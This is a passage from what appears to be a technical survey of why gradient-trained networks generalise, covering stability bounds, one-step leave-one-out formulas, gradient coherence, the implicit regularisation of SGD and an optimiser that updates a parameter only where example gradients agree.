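Deora, Ghaderi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Optimization and Generalization of Multi-head Attention*, adapt the argument to attention, the part of a transformer that lets each token in a text draw on the others. An attention layer has several heads, and the proof uses their number in place of width. The theorem covers one attention layer trained by full-batch gradient descent on the logistic loss. It assumes that the gradients of the layer's output at the starting point separate the classes with a fixed margin. After about n steps,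 the expected gap is of order 1/n up to logarithms. The number of heads need only grow like ln⁶n, but for 50,000 examples that is 1.6 million, before multiplying by a further factor that grows with the fourth power of the token dimension.

*Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the requirement that steps shrink like 1/t when the loss is not convex. It allows steps of order 1/√t for networks whose output is multiplied by a³ when all the weights are multiplied by a. A network of three layers with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, has this property. More layers can be added below these three if the added layers have normalised weights.

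Scaling the weights of such a network does not change which class it predicts, so Ma and colleagues measure all risks after rescaling the parameter vector to length 1. After rescaling, a step of size η on parameters of length r is equivalent to a step of size ηr. Their loss, max(0, −y × output), shrinks the weights during training as long as some loss remains. If r falls like 1/√t, a step of order 1/√t is equivalent to one of order 1/t, the order used in the old proof, so the larger steps are compatible with that proof.

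The resulting bound on the gap is a constant times T^q/n, where q = m₁/(m₁ + 1) and m₁ depends on the range and smoothness of the loss. The exponent q can be very close to 1. With the constants from Ma and colleagues' worked example, where losses lie between 1 and 2.83, m₁ is at least 34. For n = 50,000, the bound is then 0.88 after one epoch and 8.2 after ten, although the gap cannot exceed 1.83.

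The theorem also requires the training risk to stay above half the lowest possible population risk, which must be positive. Ma and colleagues show that a condition of this kind is unavoidable, because a training risk below that level implies a large gap between training and population risk. But the condition excludes the networks that prompted the objection, which fit their random labels almost perfectly.

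### Lower bounds for stability

*Stability of SGD* shows that the original bounds for convex and strongly convex losses are tight up to constants, by constructing smooth losses on which SGD's uniform stability matches them. For non-convex losses with step sizes c/t and more steps than examples, it improves Hardt and colleagues' rate of T^(a/(1+a))/n to T^a/n^(1+a), where a = βc, and proves that the new rate is the best possible for small a. With constant step sizes, the distance between two runs can grow exponentially.

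The non-convex constructions use quadratic losses with some negative curvature, like the earlier example −(β/2)w². The paired networks that Hardt and colleagues trained did not separate exponentially, so a better theory would need to use some property of real networks that these quadratics lack. The constructions address only the worst case over datasets, and *Stability of SGD* leaves open whether average stability has similar lower bounds.

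Losses with kinks are less stable even when they are convex. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − y w·x), used in support vector machines, has a kink where y w·x = 1. Two nearby parameter vectors on opposite sides of a kink can have gradients that differ by as much as 2L. Convexity still ensures that the gradient difference g satisfies g·(v − w) ≥ 0, so a shared example adds at most η²‖g‖² ≤ 4η²L² to the squared distance. Over T steps this can build up to a distance of 2ηL√T, whatever the size of the training set.

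In 2020, Bassily, Feldman, Guzmán and Talwar proved that the uniform stability of SGD on such losses is of order

L²(η√T + ηT/n)

in the worst case, until the size of the parameter region limits it. With L = 1, n = 10,000 and one epoch of steps of size 0.01, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.01. To bring both down to order 1/√n, SGD can take n² steps of size n^(−3/2). Lei and Ying reached the same prescription for the hinge loss. For 50,000 examples it means 50,000 epochs.

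### Convex problems where longer training overfits

Poor stability does not prove that a method overfits. One pass of SGD with steps of order 1/√n has an excess risk of only order 1/√n on any convex Lipschitz loss with bounded parameters, even if the loss is not smooth. The proof does not rely on stability, because SGD has not used any example before the step that uses it.

Amir, Koren and Livni showed in 2021 that, on some non-smooth convex losses, full-batch gradient descent can still have a constant excess risk after as many steps as SGD needs to reach a small one. To guarantee an excess risk of ε, SGD needs about 1/ε² steps and full-batch descent about 1/ε⁴.

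Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni found in 2025 that a second pass over the data can raise SGD's excess risk to a constant, even with steps of order 1/√n, for which one pass gives the optimal rate. From the second pass onwards, the worst-case excess risk is of order 1/(ηT) + η√T, where the second term matches the instability caused by kinks in the loss. If SGD samples with replacement, the same can happen after about n ln n steps.

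For smooth convex losses, by contrast, Hardt and colleagues' bound on the gap is still only 0.04 after two epochs with L = 1, 10,000 examples, steps of size 0.01 and β at most 200. The non-smooth constructions are deliberately extreme, high-dimensional problems, and practitioners routinely train networks for many epochs without a collapse in the second. But these constructions do rule out any general theorem that multi-pass SGD generalises well on convex Lipschitz losses at the usual step sizes. ReLU networks are also non-smooth, so a guarantee for them needs a further assumption about the network or the data.

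Many researchers have observed that networks generalise better when training ends in a flat region of the loss, which makes low curvature a popular candidate explanation for generalisation. In *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025), Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren tested this idea on smooth convex losses. They constructed problems in which a flat minimum of the training risk has a constant population risk while a sharp minimum generalises optimally. Gradient descent on the highest loss in a small neighbourhood, a method designed to find flat minima, finds one in their construction that can still generalise badly. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which approximates this method with less computation, can end at a sharp minimum that also generalises badly.

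A smooth version of the earlier problem with hidden coordinates shows why flatness can fail to predict generalisation. If the loss is half the squared length of the revealed part of w, the training risk has the same Hessian everywhere, so all its minima are equally flat. The zero vector has a population risk of 0, but a unit vector along a coordinate that no training example reveals has a population risk of ¼. The training risk is flat along that coordinate only because the sample contains no information about it.

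### Values for a trained network

Of the works in this section, only Kuzborskij and Lampert evaluate their bound on a trained network, a convolutional network with 18,000 parameters trained on MNIST. They estimated L ≈ 79 and β ≈ 1,692 from the largest gradient and Hessian norms recorded during training, and set c = 0.001. Their bound was roughly a tenth of Hardt and colleagues', and starting from partly trained parameters lowered it further.

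With these constants, Hardt and colleagues' formula gives 0.068 for one pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images, so a bound ten times tighter would be about 0.007. Both values are well below 1, but neither is a guaranteed bound, because the norms may be larger elsewhere than the largest seen in one run. The theorems also assume that no loss exceeds 1, but the usual classification losses can.

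Another problem with the tighter value is that Kuzborskij and Lampert's theorem does not cover the run whose bound they plotted. The theorem requires c to be at most 1/β, which is 0.0006 here, and also at most 1/(16β² ln²T), which is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. With steps that small, a whole pass could not change any loss by more than 0.00002, so the network would barely train.

Hardt and colleagues' formula has no such limit on c, so 0.068 is the more defensible figure. But it applies to a single pass with steps that shrink from 0.001 in proportion to 1/t, and it is a uniform bound, so if it is valid, the same training could not fit random labels. Ma and colleagues trained a larger network, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but only to compare step-size schedules, and they did not calculate their bound for it. Steps of order 1/√t trained the network faster and gave better test accuracy than steps of order 1/t.

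## The leave-one-out difference after a single gradient step

The upper bounds so far are often much larger than the actual effect of one example. For a single gradient step, a Taylor expansion estimates that effect directly. The estimate uses only gradients at the current parameters. Unlike a worst-case L or β, these gradients change when the labels change.

### Two first-order expansions

A first-order approximation keeps the terms proportional to a small quantity and drops terms in its higher powers. In leave-one-out work, "first-order" can refer to either of two small quantities.

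One approximation is first-order in the step size η. If a step moves the parameters from w to w − ηu, the loss on an example z changes by −η ∇ℓ(w; z)·u, plus a remainder of order η². This approximation removes the left-out example from the step completely and linearises only the change in loss, so it can be accurate even when the batch has just two examples.

The other small quantity is the weight of an example in the training risk. Litman and Guo multiply the weight of example i by 1 − λ and raise the other weights slightly to keep the total the same. All examples count equally at λ = 0, and example i is removed at λ = 1. The approximation takes the rate at which the training result changes at λ = 0 and assumes it stays constant up to λ = 1. This works best when each example is a small part of the dataset, and training can be long if its result varies smoothly with the weights. Unrolling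 and influence functions are both expansions of this kind.

The coin example shows where each expansion works. With 55 heads in 100 tosses, leaving one head out of full training raises the loss on it by 0.00822, and the expansion in the weight gives 0.00818. With one head and one tail, leaving out the head raises its loss by 1.5, but the same expansion gives only 1, because half the data has been removed. If training on those two tosses is instead a single step of size 0.1, the loss rises by 0.105, and the expansion in the step size gives 0.1. That expansion becomes inaccurate over long training. After 100 steps on 100 tosses, it gives an expected gap of 0.1, while the true value is 0.0100.

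For one step, the two expansions agree to first order in the step size η, because the new parameters depend linearly on the weights. We use the expansion in η for the rest of this section.

### One step on fresh examples

Let w be the current parameters and z₁, …, z_N a batch of examples not used to produce w. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on zᵢ at w, and ḡ the average of the N gradients. Each gᵢ has expected value G, the gradient of the population risk, and covariance matrix Σ. The step is w⁺ = w − ηḡ.

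To first order, the step lowers the population risk by η G·ḡ and the average loss on the batch by η ḡ·ḡ. The expected value of G·ḡ is ‖G‖². For the other product, write

‖ḡ‖² = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ gᵢ·gⱼ.

The N(N − 1) products of two different examples each have expected value ‖G‖², because the examples are independent. The N products of an example with itself each have expected value ‖G‖² + tr Σ. Dividing the total by N² gives ‖G‖² + tr Σ/N, so on average

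- the population risk falls by η‖G‖²,
- the training risk falls by η‖G‖² + η tr Σ/N, and
- the generalisation gap grows by η tr Σ/N.

*SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error* (Roberts, 2021), first presented at a workshop in 2018, derived this formula. *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) derived it separately. The formula quantifies Kearns and Ron's intuition for a single gradient step.

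For the coin at w = 0, the gradient on a toss z is −z, so G = 0 and tr Σ = 1. With η = 0.1 and N = 100, the gap grows by 0.1 × 1/100 = 0.001, the value in the earlier table. The population risk does not fall, because G = 0, so the growth in the gap equals the whole fall in training risk. If 80 per cent of tosses come up heads, G is −0.6 and tr Σ is 0.64. The population risk then falls by 0.036 and the training risk by 0.03664, so the gap grows by only 0.00064. Liu and colleagues call the fall in population risk divided by the fall in training risk the one-step generalisation ratio. It is 0 for the fair coin and 0.98 for the biased one.

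Roberts's general formula allows the step to use one set of examples, B, while another set, A, measures the loss. The average loss on A then falls by

η (‖G‖² + |A ∩ B| tr Σ/(|A| |B|)).

Suppose that B is a batch of b examples from a training set of n, and that w does not yet depend on any of them. A gradient step on B increases the gap between the population risk and the loss on the batch by η tr Σ/b. It increases the gap for the whole training set by η tr Σ/n, whatever the batch size, which is why SGD and full-batch descent had the same training-set gap after one step in the coin example. With a batch of one toss, the gap on that toss is 0.1, a hundred times the gap on the full sample.

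If the loss is L-Lipschitz, tr Σ is at most L², so the formula's value is at most half of Hardt and colleagues' one-step bound for convex losses, 2ηL²/n. The formula also holds for non-convex losses.

Adam and similar optimisers multiply each coordinate of the gradient by its own factor pⱼ. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) extends the calculation to these optimisers. Each parameter's contribution to the gap is then its gradient variance multiplied by its pⱼ. The derivation treats the factors as independent of the batch, which is only approximately true for Adam because its factors depend partly on the current gradient.

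### Leaving each example out of the step

The one-step formula contains Σ, which depends on the unknown data distribution. Litman and Guo estimate the same effect from a single batch of b examples by evaluating each one after a step that uses only the other b − 1:

w₋ₐ = w − (η/(b − 1)) Σ_{c≠a} g_c.

To first order, this step lowers the loss on zₐ by (η/(b − 1)) Σ_{c≠a} gₐ·g_c. Averaging over the batch gives

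average leave-one-out improvement = η · (1/(b(b − 1))) Σ_{a≠c} gₐ·g_c,

which is η times the mean dot product between the gradients of distinct examples. The dot product is positive when a step on one example also lowers the loss on the other.

There is a shorter form that needs no sum over pairs. All b² dot products, including those of an example with itself, add up to b²‖ḡ‖². The b products of an example with itself add up to b(‖ḡ‖² + tr Σ_B), where Σ_B is the covariance matrix of the gradients in the batch, with divisor b. Subtracting the second sum from the first and dividing by b(b − 1) gives

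average leave-one-out improvement = η (‖ḡ‖² − tr Σ_B/(b − 1)).

The ordinary step lowers the average loss on the batch by η‖ḡ‖². This exceeds the average leave-one-out decrease by η tr Σ_B/(b − 1), which is therefore an estimate of how much the generalisation gap grows. Because Σ_B is computed with divisor b, its expected value is (b − 1)/b times Σ. The expected value of the estimate is therefore η tr Σ/b, which agrees with Roberts.

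The missing products gₐ·gₐ are where self-influence enters. In the full step, zₐ contributes −(η/b)gₐ to the move, which lowers the loss on zₐ itself by (η/b)‖gₐ‖². Taking zₐ out removes this contribution and also raises the weight of every other example from 1/b to 1/(b − 1). The net effect on the loss on zₐ is its self-influence under deletion,

(η/(b − 1)) gₐ·(gₐ − ḡ),

and the average of this over the batch is exactly η tr Σ_B/(b − 1).

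Take three examples with gradients (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 0), whose average is (1, 0).

| Gradient | Fall in its own loss, full step | Fall in its own loss, step without it | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | η | η/2 | η/2 |
| (1, −1) | η | η/2 | η/2 |
| (1, 0) | η | η | 0 |
| Average | η | 2η/3 | η/3 |

The three dot products between distinct examples are 0, 1 and 1, with mean 2/3. The short form gives the same answer, since ‖ḡ‖² = 1, tr Σ_B = 2/3 and b − 1 = 2. All three examples have the same gradient in the first parameter, so the whole gap comes from the second, where two of the gradients have opposite signs. The third example has no self-influence because the other two gradients average to its own.

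Deleting an example leaves one fewer for the gradient step. Earlier, this made the average self-influence differ slightly from the generalisation gap. To first order, this difference vanishes because the expected fall in population risk, η‖G‖², does not depend on the number of examples. For one step on 100 coin tosses, the difference is 0.0000005.

Like leave-one-out error in general, the estimate is right on average but can be wrong for a particular batch. For the fair coin at w = 0, no step changes the population risk to first order, but the leave-one-out improvement is −0.0010 with 50 heads, 0 with 55 and 0.0030 with 60.

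Training software usually returns only a batch's average gradient, not the gradient of each example, but these averages are enough to compute the full dataset's version of tr Σ_B/(b − 1). Litman and Guo show that, for batches of size b drawn without replacement from n examples at fixed parameters, it equals the total variance of the batches' average gradients multiplied by b/(n − b). For batches of 500 from 50,000 examples, this factor is about 0.01. The result is approximate in real training because the parameters move between batches.

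### Steps that are not small

Both derivations drop terms of order η². If the loss is β-smooth, the first-order estimate of the change in a loss after a step −ηḡ is off by at most (β/2)η²‖ḡ‖². The gap involves two losses, so its error is at most βη²‖ḡ‖². On average, and relative to the main term η tr Σ/N, this limit equals

βη (1 + N‖G‖²/tr Σ).

A small βη is therefore not enough to make the limit useful. For the coin with 80 per cent heads, βη is 0.1 and N‖G‖²/tr Σ is about 56, so the permitted error is nearly six times the gap.

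The actual error in that example is zero. The second-order term is ½η² ḡᵀHḡ for the population risk and ½η² ḡᵀH_B ḡ for the loss on the batch, where H and H_B are the corresponding Hessians. Only the difference between these terms affects the gap, and for the coin both Hessians equal 1. For other quadratic losses and fresh batches, the expected difference shrinks like 1/N, as the main term does, and is at most about 2βη‖G‖/√(tr Σ) times the main term.

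Each risk separately does feel the second-order term. McCandlish and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, expand the expected loss after a noisy step, and *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) starts from the same formula:

E R(w⁺) ≈ R(w) − η‖G‖² + ½η² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/N).

Variation between examples raises the population risk only through the last term, which is of order η². So at first order the gap grows because the training risk falls by more than the population risk. The two parts of the second-order term are equal when N is tr(HΣ)/GᵀHG, which McCandlish and colleagues call the noise scale. It is 1.8 tosses for the coin with 80 per cent heads. For the fair coin it is infinite, since any step away from w = 0 raises the population risk.

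In neural networks, ordinary step sizes are often too large for the first-order estimate of the training loss to be accurate. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, use the directional sharpness, uᵀHu/(u·g), for a step −ηu, where g is the training gradient and H is the Hessian. When it reaches 2/η, the second-order term cancels the decrease in loss predicted by the first-order term. In small networks trained with SGD on CIFAR-10, directional sharpness rose to about this threshold and then oscillated around it. For larger models, Kalra and colleagues lengthened a trial step until the loss rose, which takes five or six loss evaluations and no Hessian. They found with this method that curvature also increases during the training of OLMo-2 language models, which they studied at sizes up to seven billion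 parameters.

Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, measured the corresponding quantity for SGD, the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient. They call its average, weighted by squared gradient length, the batch sharpness. In image networks it rose to about 2/η and stayed there across a range of batch sizes and step sizes. At that level, a step leaves the loss on its own batch unchanged on average to second order, whereas the first-order formula gives a fall of η‖ḡ‖². *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports a batch sharpness of about 183 for batches of 100 with 2/η = 200, so the second-order term cancels about 92 per cent of the first-order fall.

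The gap formula has this problem too. Andreyev and Beneventano found that the largest eigenvalue of the full training set's Hessian stays below the batch sharpness, and further below it for smaller batches. A batch's loss therefore curves more along the batch's gradient than the full training loss does, so the two second-order terms don't cancel. With step sizes like these, η tr Σ/N is best read as the rate at which the gap grows at the very start of a step.

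### Why the batch must be fresh

Both averages over batches require w to be independent of the examples in the step. Huszár, in *Notes on "SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error"*, points out that this holds at every step only if training never reuses data. In multi-pass training, w depends on the examples, so their gradients need not have the same distribution as gradients on fresh data, and the argument fails. The mean training gradient can differ from G, and the training gradients become dependent on one another because they all depend on the same w.

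Even in the first pass, SGD has already used the examples from earlier batches, so the formula gives the growth of the gap on the current batch but not on those examples.

The formulas fail badly for the fully trained coin. At w = z̄ the average training gradient is zero, so another full-batch step changes neither the population risk nor the gap. But with 55 heads, η tr Σ_B/(b − 1) is still 0.001, so the leave-one-out formula gives a rise of 0.001 in both. Fresh batches could not all have an average gradient of zero, because the expected value of ‖ḡ‖² would be at least tr Σ/N. If ‖ḡ‖² on the training examples is repeatedly much smaller than that, w must depend on those examples. Leaving an example out of the current step does not remove the effect it had on w in earlier steps.

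Litman and Guo bound the error that reused batches introduce. If the one-step leave-one-out risk is at most M in absolute value, the error is at most 2M times the total variation distance between the distribution of the batch given the training history and that of a fresh batch. This distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, is 0 throughout the first pass. In later passes, it is 1 if the history includes the training examples themselves and the data have a continuous distribution. The bound is then 2M, which is uninformative because the risk cannot exceed M.

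Liu and colleagues assume that training and test gradients have the same distribution, and they restrict their derivation to early training. They tested the formula for the one-step generalisation ratio on MNIST by training small convolutional networks on ten separate samples of the data, using full-batch descent with a step size of 0.001, and comparing the measured ratio with the one calculated from gradients. Across the experiments, they varied the training set size from 1,000 to 15,000, the share of random labels from 0 to 50 per cent, and the network width.

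Early in training, the measured and calculated ratios nearly matched in all these settings. The gap between them grew as training went on, although they were still highly correlated at epoch 2,500. Liu and colleagues found the same behaviour on CIFAR-10. So late in training, the formula still helps to rank settings but no longer gives the right values. Because the step size was small, the experiment tested the fresh-batch condition much more than the effect of dropping the second-order terms.

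Before any averaging, the change in the gap to first order is η ḡ·(ḡ − G), which holds whether or not the batch is fresh. Roberts uses this expression to correct the formula for training and test gradients that have diverged. Let G_train and Σ_train be the mean and covariance of the per-example gradients on the training data, and G_test the mean gradient on fresh data. The gap then grows by

η tr Σ_train/N + η G_train·(G_train − G_test).

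Roberts's paper prints the last bracket with the opposite sign, but its unaveraged expression gives the sign used here. The first term comes from drawing N examples at random from the training data and measuring the gap on those same N examples. A full-batch step on a given dataset involves no such draw, so only the second term remains.

After ten full-batch steps on the coin with 55 heads, w is 0.065, G_train is −0.035 and G_test is 0.065. The two gradients have opposite signs, so the next step lowers the training risk and raises the population risk. The gap grows by 0.00035, exactly the value the second term gives, while the fresh-batch formula gives 0.001.

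Roberts suggests measuring overfitting by the divergence between the two mean gradients. But estimating G_test requires held-out examples, and one could use the same examples to measure the gap directly.

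## Gradient agreement as an explanation of generalisation and as a training rule

Suppose we take a small gradient step on a fresh batch, and measure how much the loss on each example falls when that example is left out of the step. This improvement depends only on dot products between the gradients of different examples. This suggests that networks generalise when those gradients point in similar directions, and that they might generalise better if training ignored directions in which the gradients conflict.

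### The coherent-gradients hypothesis

*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) proposes that gradient descent generalises because similar examples have similar gradients. The average gradient is strongest in directions that many examples share, because their contributions add up there, so each step moves the parameters furthest in those directions. Training therefore favours changes that lower the loss on many examples at once. Removing one example barely weakens a direction that many others share, but it can eliminate a direction that no other example shares. If the examples have nothing in common, gradient descent can still fit them one by one, but what it learns is useless for new data.

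Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) illustrate this in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* with a linear model and four training examples. Each example has its own feature, and all four share another feature that predicts the label. Starting from zero, gradient descent moves the shared weight four times as fast as each individual weight, and ends with a weight of 0.8 on the shared feature and 0.2 on each of the others. On a fifth example, whose own feature never occurred in training, the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.02. If we delete the shared feature, the model still fits the four examples perfectly, but the loss on the fifth stays at 0.5. The leave-one-out error is 0.031 with the shared feature and 0.5 without it.

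### Counting the examples that each example helps

Chatterjee and Zielinski define coherence as

α = ‖G‖² / E‖g‖² = ‖G‖² / (‖G‖² + tr Σ),

where g is the gradient on a random example, G its mean and Σ its covariance. To first order, α is the fall in average loss from one common step, divided by the average fall if every example could have a step of its own. It is 1 if all the gradients are identical and 0 if their mean is zero.

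For a sample of m examples with average gradient ḡ, they report m times the sample coherence:

C = m‖ḡ‖² / ((1/m) Σ ‖gᵢ‖²).

Perpendicular gradients give C = 1 and identical ones give C = m, so they interpret C as the number of examples that each example helps, including itself. In the linear problem, C is 2.5 with the shared feature and 1 without it.

Substituting C into the one-step formula also shows that a fraction (m/(m − 1))(1 − 1/C) of the fall in loss remains when each example is left out of the step. This fraction is 80 per cent for the linear problem with the shared feature and zero without that feature. It is 95 per cent in a large sample with C = 20.

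Chatterjee and Zielinski put coherence into the paired-run argument of Hardt and colleagues. At fixed parameters, the squared distance between the gradients of two independent examples averages 2 tr Σ, which equals 2(1 − α)E‖g‖². If the loss is L-Lipschitz and β-smooth, their theorem limits the absolute expected gap after T steps on n examples to

(L²/n) Σₜ ηₜ √(2(1 − α(wₜ₋₁))) Πₖ₍ₖ>ₜ₎ (1 + ηₖβ).

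The theorem covers SGD and full-batch descent, needs no convexity and allows any step sizes. Coherence matters most early in training, because later steps can magnify an early separation. But the product can grow exponentially, and Chatterjee and Zielinski call the bound extremely loose and useful only qualitatively.

### Real images, noise images and wrong labels

In their main experiment, Chatterjee and Zielinski trained ResNet-50, an image network, once on ImageNet and once on a version with every image replaced by random noise. They used plain SGD with a step size of 0.5 and batches of 4,096. Both networks fitted their training data, but only the one trained on real images did better than chance on test images. On real images, the coherence C, measured on 50,000 examples, rose from about 1 to a peak near 40, stayed around 20 while the loss was falling, and returned to about 1. On noise,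 it usually stayed below 5.

These values support the hypothesis, but the bound cannot account for the difference between real images and noise. For fresh examples, C is roughly 1 + mα, so a peak of 40 among 50,000 examples means α is about 0.0008. The coherence factor in the bound is then only 0.04 per cent smaller than it would be with no coherence.

When Chatterjee and Zielinski repeated the experiment with AlexNet, the result fit their hypothesis less well. C reached 40 even on pure noise, although its peak on real images was more than twice as high and came much earlier. They attribute the high value on noise to averaging coherence over the whole network. In the first layer, C was close to 1 for noise and much higher for real images, while in the later, fully connected layers it was similar for both. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and the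 hypothesis doesn't specify in advance which layers should count. Caution is also needed because C, like the one-step formulas, predicts the effect on new data only when the network hasn't already trained on the examples.

Noise images involve a different kind of randomness from the random labels of Zhang and colleagues. Chatterjee studied label noise on MNIST by training networks with one hidden layer after shuffling the labels of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the training images. All five networks eventually fitted their training data perfectly, but more noise made training slower, and the networks learned correctly labelled images before mislabelled ones. With 25 or 50 per cent noise, the correct images contributed most of the fall in loss at first, and the mislabelled ones contributed most once the network had fitted the rest. With 75 per cent noise, the correct images never contributed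 most of the fall, so Chatterjee instead compared the average contribution per image over the first ten steps. He called the difference between correct and mislabelled images "somewhat significant but not overwhelmingly so".

The hypothesis may also explain why networks learn some images early. Chatterjee and Zielinski built one dataset from ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 reliably learns early and another from those it learns late. The early images had higher coherence and a smaller generalisation gap. A network trained on the late images labelled only 17 per cent of the early ones correctly, compared with 71 per cent for a network trained on other early images. The late images are therefore not just harder versions of the early ones, because training on harder versions would also have taught the network to label the early images.

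### Training without the weak directions

Correlations like these do not show whether weak directions cause overfitting. Chatterjee and Zielinski tested this by changing the optimiser. For each parameter, they clipped the most extreme per-example gradients in a batch before averaging. On MNIST, stronger clipping reduced overfitting. It also slowed the fitting of random labels much more than the fitting of true ones.

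Clipping requires a separate gradient for every example, so for ImageNet they used a method that needed less computation. They computed average gradients for three batches of 256 and updated each parameter with the median of the three, instead of the mean that ordinary SGD would use.

| Training images | Gap with the mean | Gap with the median |
|---|---|---|
| All real | 47.15 points | 43.34 points |
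| Half replaced by noise | 77.13 points | 25.90 points |
| All noise | Fits the noise | Learns nothing |

With half the images replaced, the median version learned the real half and ignored the noise. This is good evidence that memorising noise depends on weak directions, but weaker evidence that the median version generalises better. The gaps between training and test accuracy imply a test accuracy of about 23 per cent for the mean version, which reached 100 per cent in training, and at most about 24 per cent for the median version, which stayed below 50 per cent in training. The median version's gap was smaller almost entirely because its training accuracy was lower.

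### Small batches as a penalty on gradient variance

Gradient variance also appears in an argument about why small batches might generalise better. Roberts compares two SGD steps, each on half of N fresh examples, with two full-batch steps of the same size on all N.

Let g₁ and g₂ be the average gradients on the two halves, and H₂ the Hessian on the second half, all at the starting point. The first SGD step changes the gradient that the second step uses, so up to terms of order η³ the parameters move by

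−η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁.

Two full-batch steps move them by −η(g₁ + g₂) + η²Hḡ, where H and ḡ are averages over all N examples. In the SGD formula, H₂ and g₁ come from different examples and are independent. In the full-batch formula, each example's Hessian also multiplies its own gradient, and such a product is half the gradient of ‖gᵢ‖². Taking expected values gives

E w_SGD = E w_full − (η²/2N) ∇ tr Σ.

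SGD therefore drifts towards parameters where gradients vary less between examples. Full-batch descent would show the same drift if we added η tr Σ/(4N) to its loss. This penalty is a quarter of the amount by which one full-batch step widens the generalisation gap. For the coin, tr Σ is the same at every w, so there is no such drift.

Roberts assumes fresh, non-overlapping batches and reports no experiments. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) quote a later result by Smith and colleagues that covers a whole epoch on a given training set. Up to higher-order terms, SGD with shuffled batches behaves as if its loss included a penalty of η/4 times the average squared length of the batch gradients, where η is the step size. For full-batch descent, the penalty is η/4 times the squared length of the full gradient. The difference between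 the two penalties is η/4 times the variance of the batch gradients, so it grows with the step size and shrinks as the batch size increases.

### Full-batch training that matches SGD

If the benefit of small batches comes from this penalty, full-batch gradient descent should match SGD once the penalty is added to its loss. Geiping and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using standard random shifts and flips of the images.

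| Training | Steps | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full-batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full-batch, longer, with a gentler step-size schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same with the penalty and doubled step size | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Small batches are therefore not necessary for good generalisation on this task. Random image changes also turned out not to matter. With ten fixed variants of each image instead, penalised full-batch training reached 95.11 per cent and SGD reached 95.20 per cent.

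Longer training and clipping recovered about 18 points of the original 20-point deficit before Geiping and colleagues added any penalty, so most of the deficit was a problem of optimisation. The penalty then raised accuracy to 94.97 per cent at the original step size, and doubling the step size added the rest. Without the penalty, doubling the step size slightly reduced accuracy. The experiment therefore supports Roberts's idea that an explicit penalty can replace SGD's noise, but the penalty accounts for only the last two points. It also acts on the whole length of the batch gradients, so the result doesn't isolate their variance.

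### Updating only where examples agree

Litman and Guo turn gradient agreement into an update rule. Suppose an optimiser multiplies the gradient for parameter k by a factor pₖ, and we may reduce that step by a further factor qₖ between 0 and 1. Let μₖ and σₖ² be the mean and variance of parameter k's gradient over a batch of b examples, with divisor b. To first order, the average leave-one-out improvement is

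η Σₖ qₖpₖ (μₖ² − σₖ²/(b − 1)).

This is largest if qₖ is 1 wherever the bracket is positive and 0 elsewhere. The rule is therefore to update a parameter only if

μₖ² > σₖ²/(b − 1).

The condition is the same as requiring Chatterjee and Zielinski's C, computed for that parameter alone, to exceed 1. It also means the mean gradient must be more than one standard error from zero. In the earlier example with gradients (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 0), the rule updates the first parameter, on which all three agree, and leaves the second unchanged. The estimated growth of the generalisation gap falls from η/3 to zero.

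The rule cannot distinguish a rare but genuine pattern from noise. Suppose some examples in a batch have the same gradient for a parameter and the others have zero. The parameter passes only if at least two examples in the batch share the pattern. A pattern present in one example per thousand appears at least once in 12 per cent of batches of 128, but at least twice in only 0.7 per cent. Conversely, an error common to all the training examples, such as a camera's tint on every photograph, passes easily.

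### The version built on Adam

Litman and Guo's algorithm avoids computing a gradient for every example. It modifies AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. For each parameter, Adam keeps running averages m of the batch gradient and v of its square, and takes a step proportional to m/√v. The new algorithm adds a third running average, s, of the squared difference between each batch gradient and the previous m. This estimates the variance of the batch gradient. After the usual corrections for starting the averages at zero, each step is multiplied by

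q = d/(d + λs), where d = max(0, m² − a s),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The factor rises smoothly from 0 as m² passes the threshold a s, and λ sets how quickly. Litman and Guo set a = 1 for fresh batches and a = b/(n − b) for a finite training set.

They tested it on three main tasks:

- Modular division: a small transformer learned to divide modulo 97 from a quarter of the possible pairs. On such tasks, networks often fit the training pairs long before they generalise, a delay known as grokking. Accuracy on the remaining pairs reached 95 per cent at step 5,950, compared with step 29,450 for AdamW.
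- A noisy physics problem: a network learned to solve the equation of a wave moving at constant speed, starting from noisy measurements. It reached a relative error of 0.40 in 1,400 iterations, compared with 3,300 for AdamW at its best step size, a 2.4-fold reduction.
- Preference training: a language model with half a billion parameters, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, learned from pairs of responses, with the preferred and rejected responses swapped in 30 per cent of the pairs. On clean pairs, it favoured the right response 64.1 per cent of the time, compared with 56.6 per cent under AdamW. Its rewards also drifted about a third as far from those of the original model.

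The results are promising but don't yet show that the leave-one-out argument explains them. In the physics problem, removing the warmup phase from the new method reduced the speed-up from 2.4-fold to 1.3-fold. In preference training, both optimisers used the same settings and q can only shorten a step, so one would expect smaller drift even if q had nothing to do with noise. The faster rise in accuracy is harder to explain that way.

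Weight decay could also explain the result of the modular-division experiment. The algorithm applies q to the gradient step but not to the decay, so a blocked parameter still shrinks. When weight decay is used, the rule therefore strengthens it relative to the gradient, and stronger weight decay can itself make grokking happen sooner. A comparison with AdamW at several decay rates would help separate the two effects.

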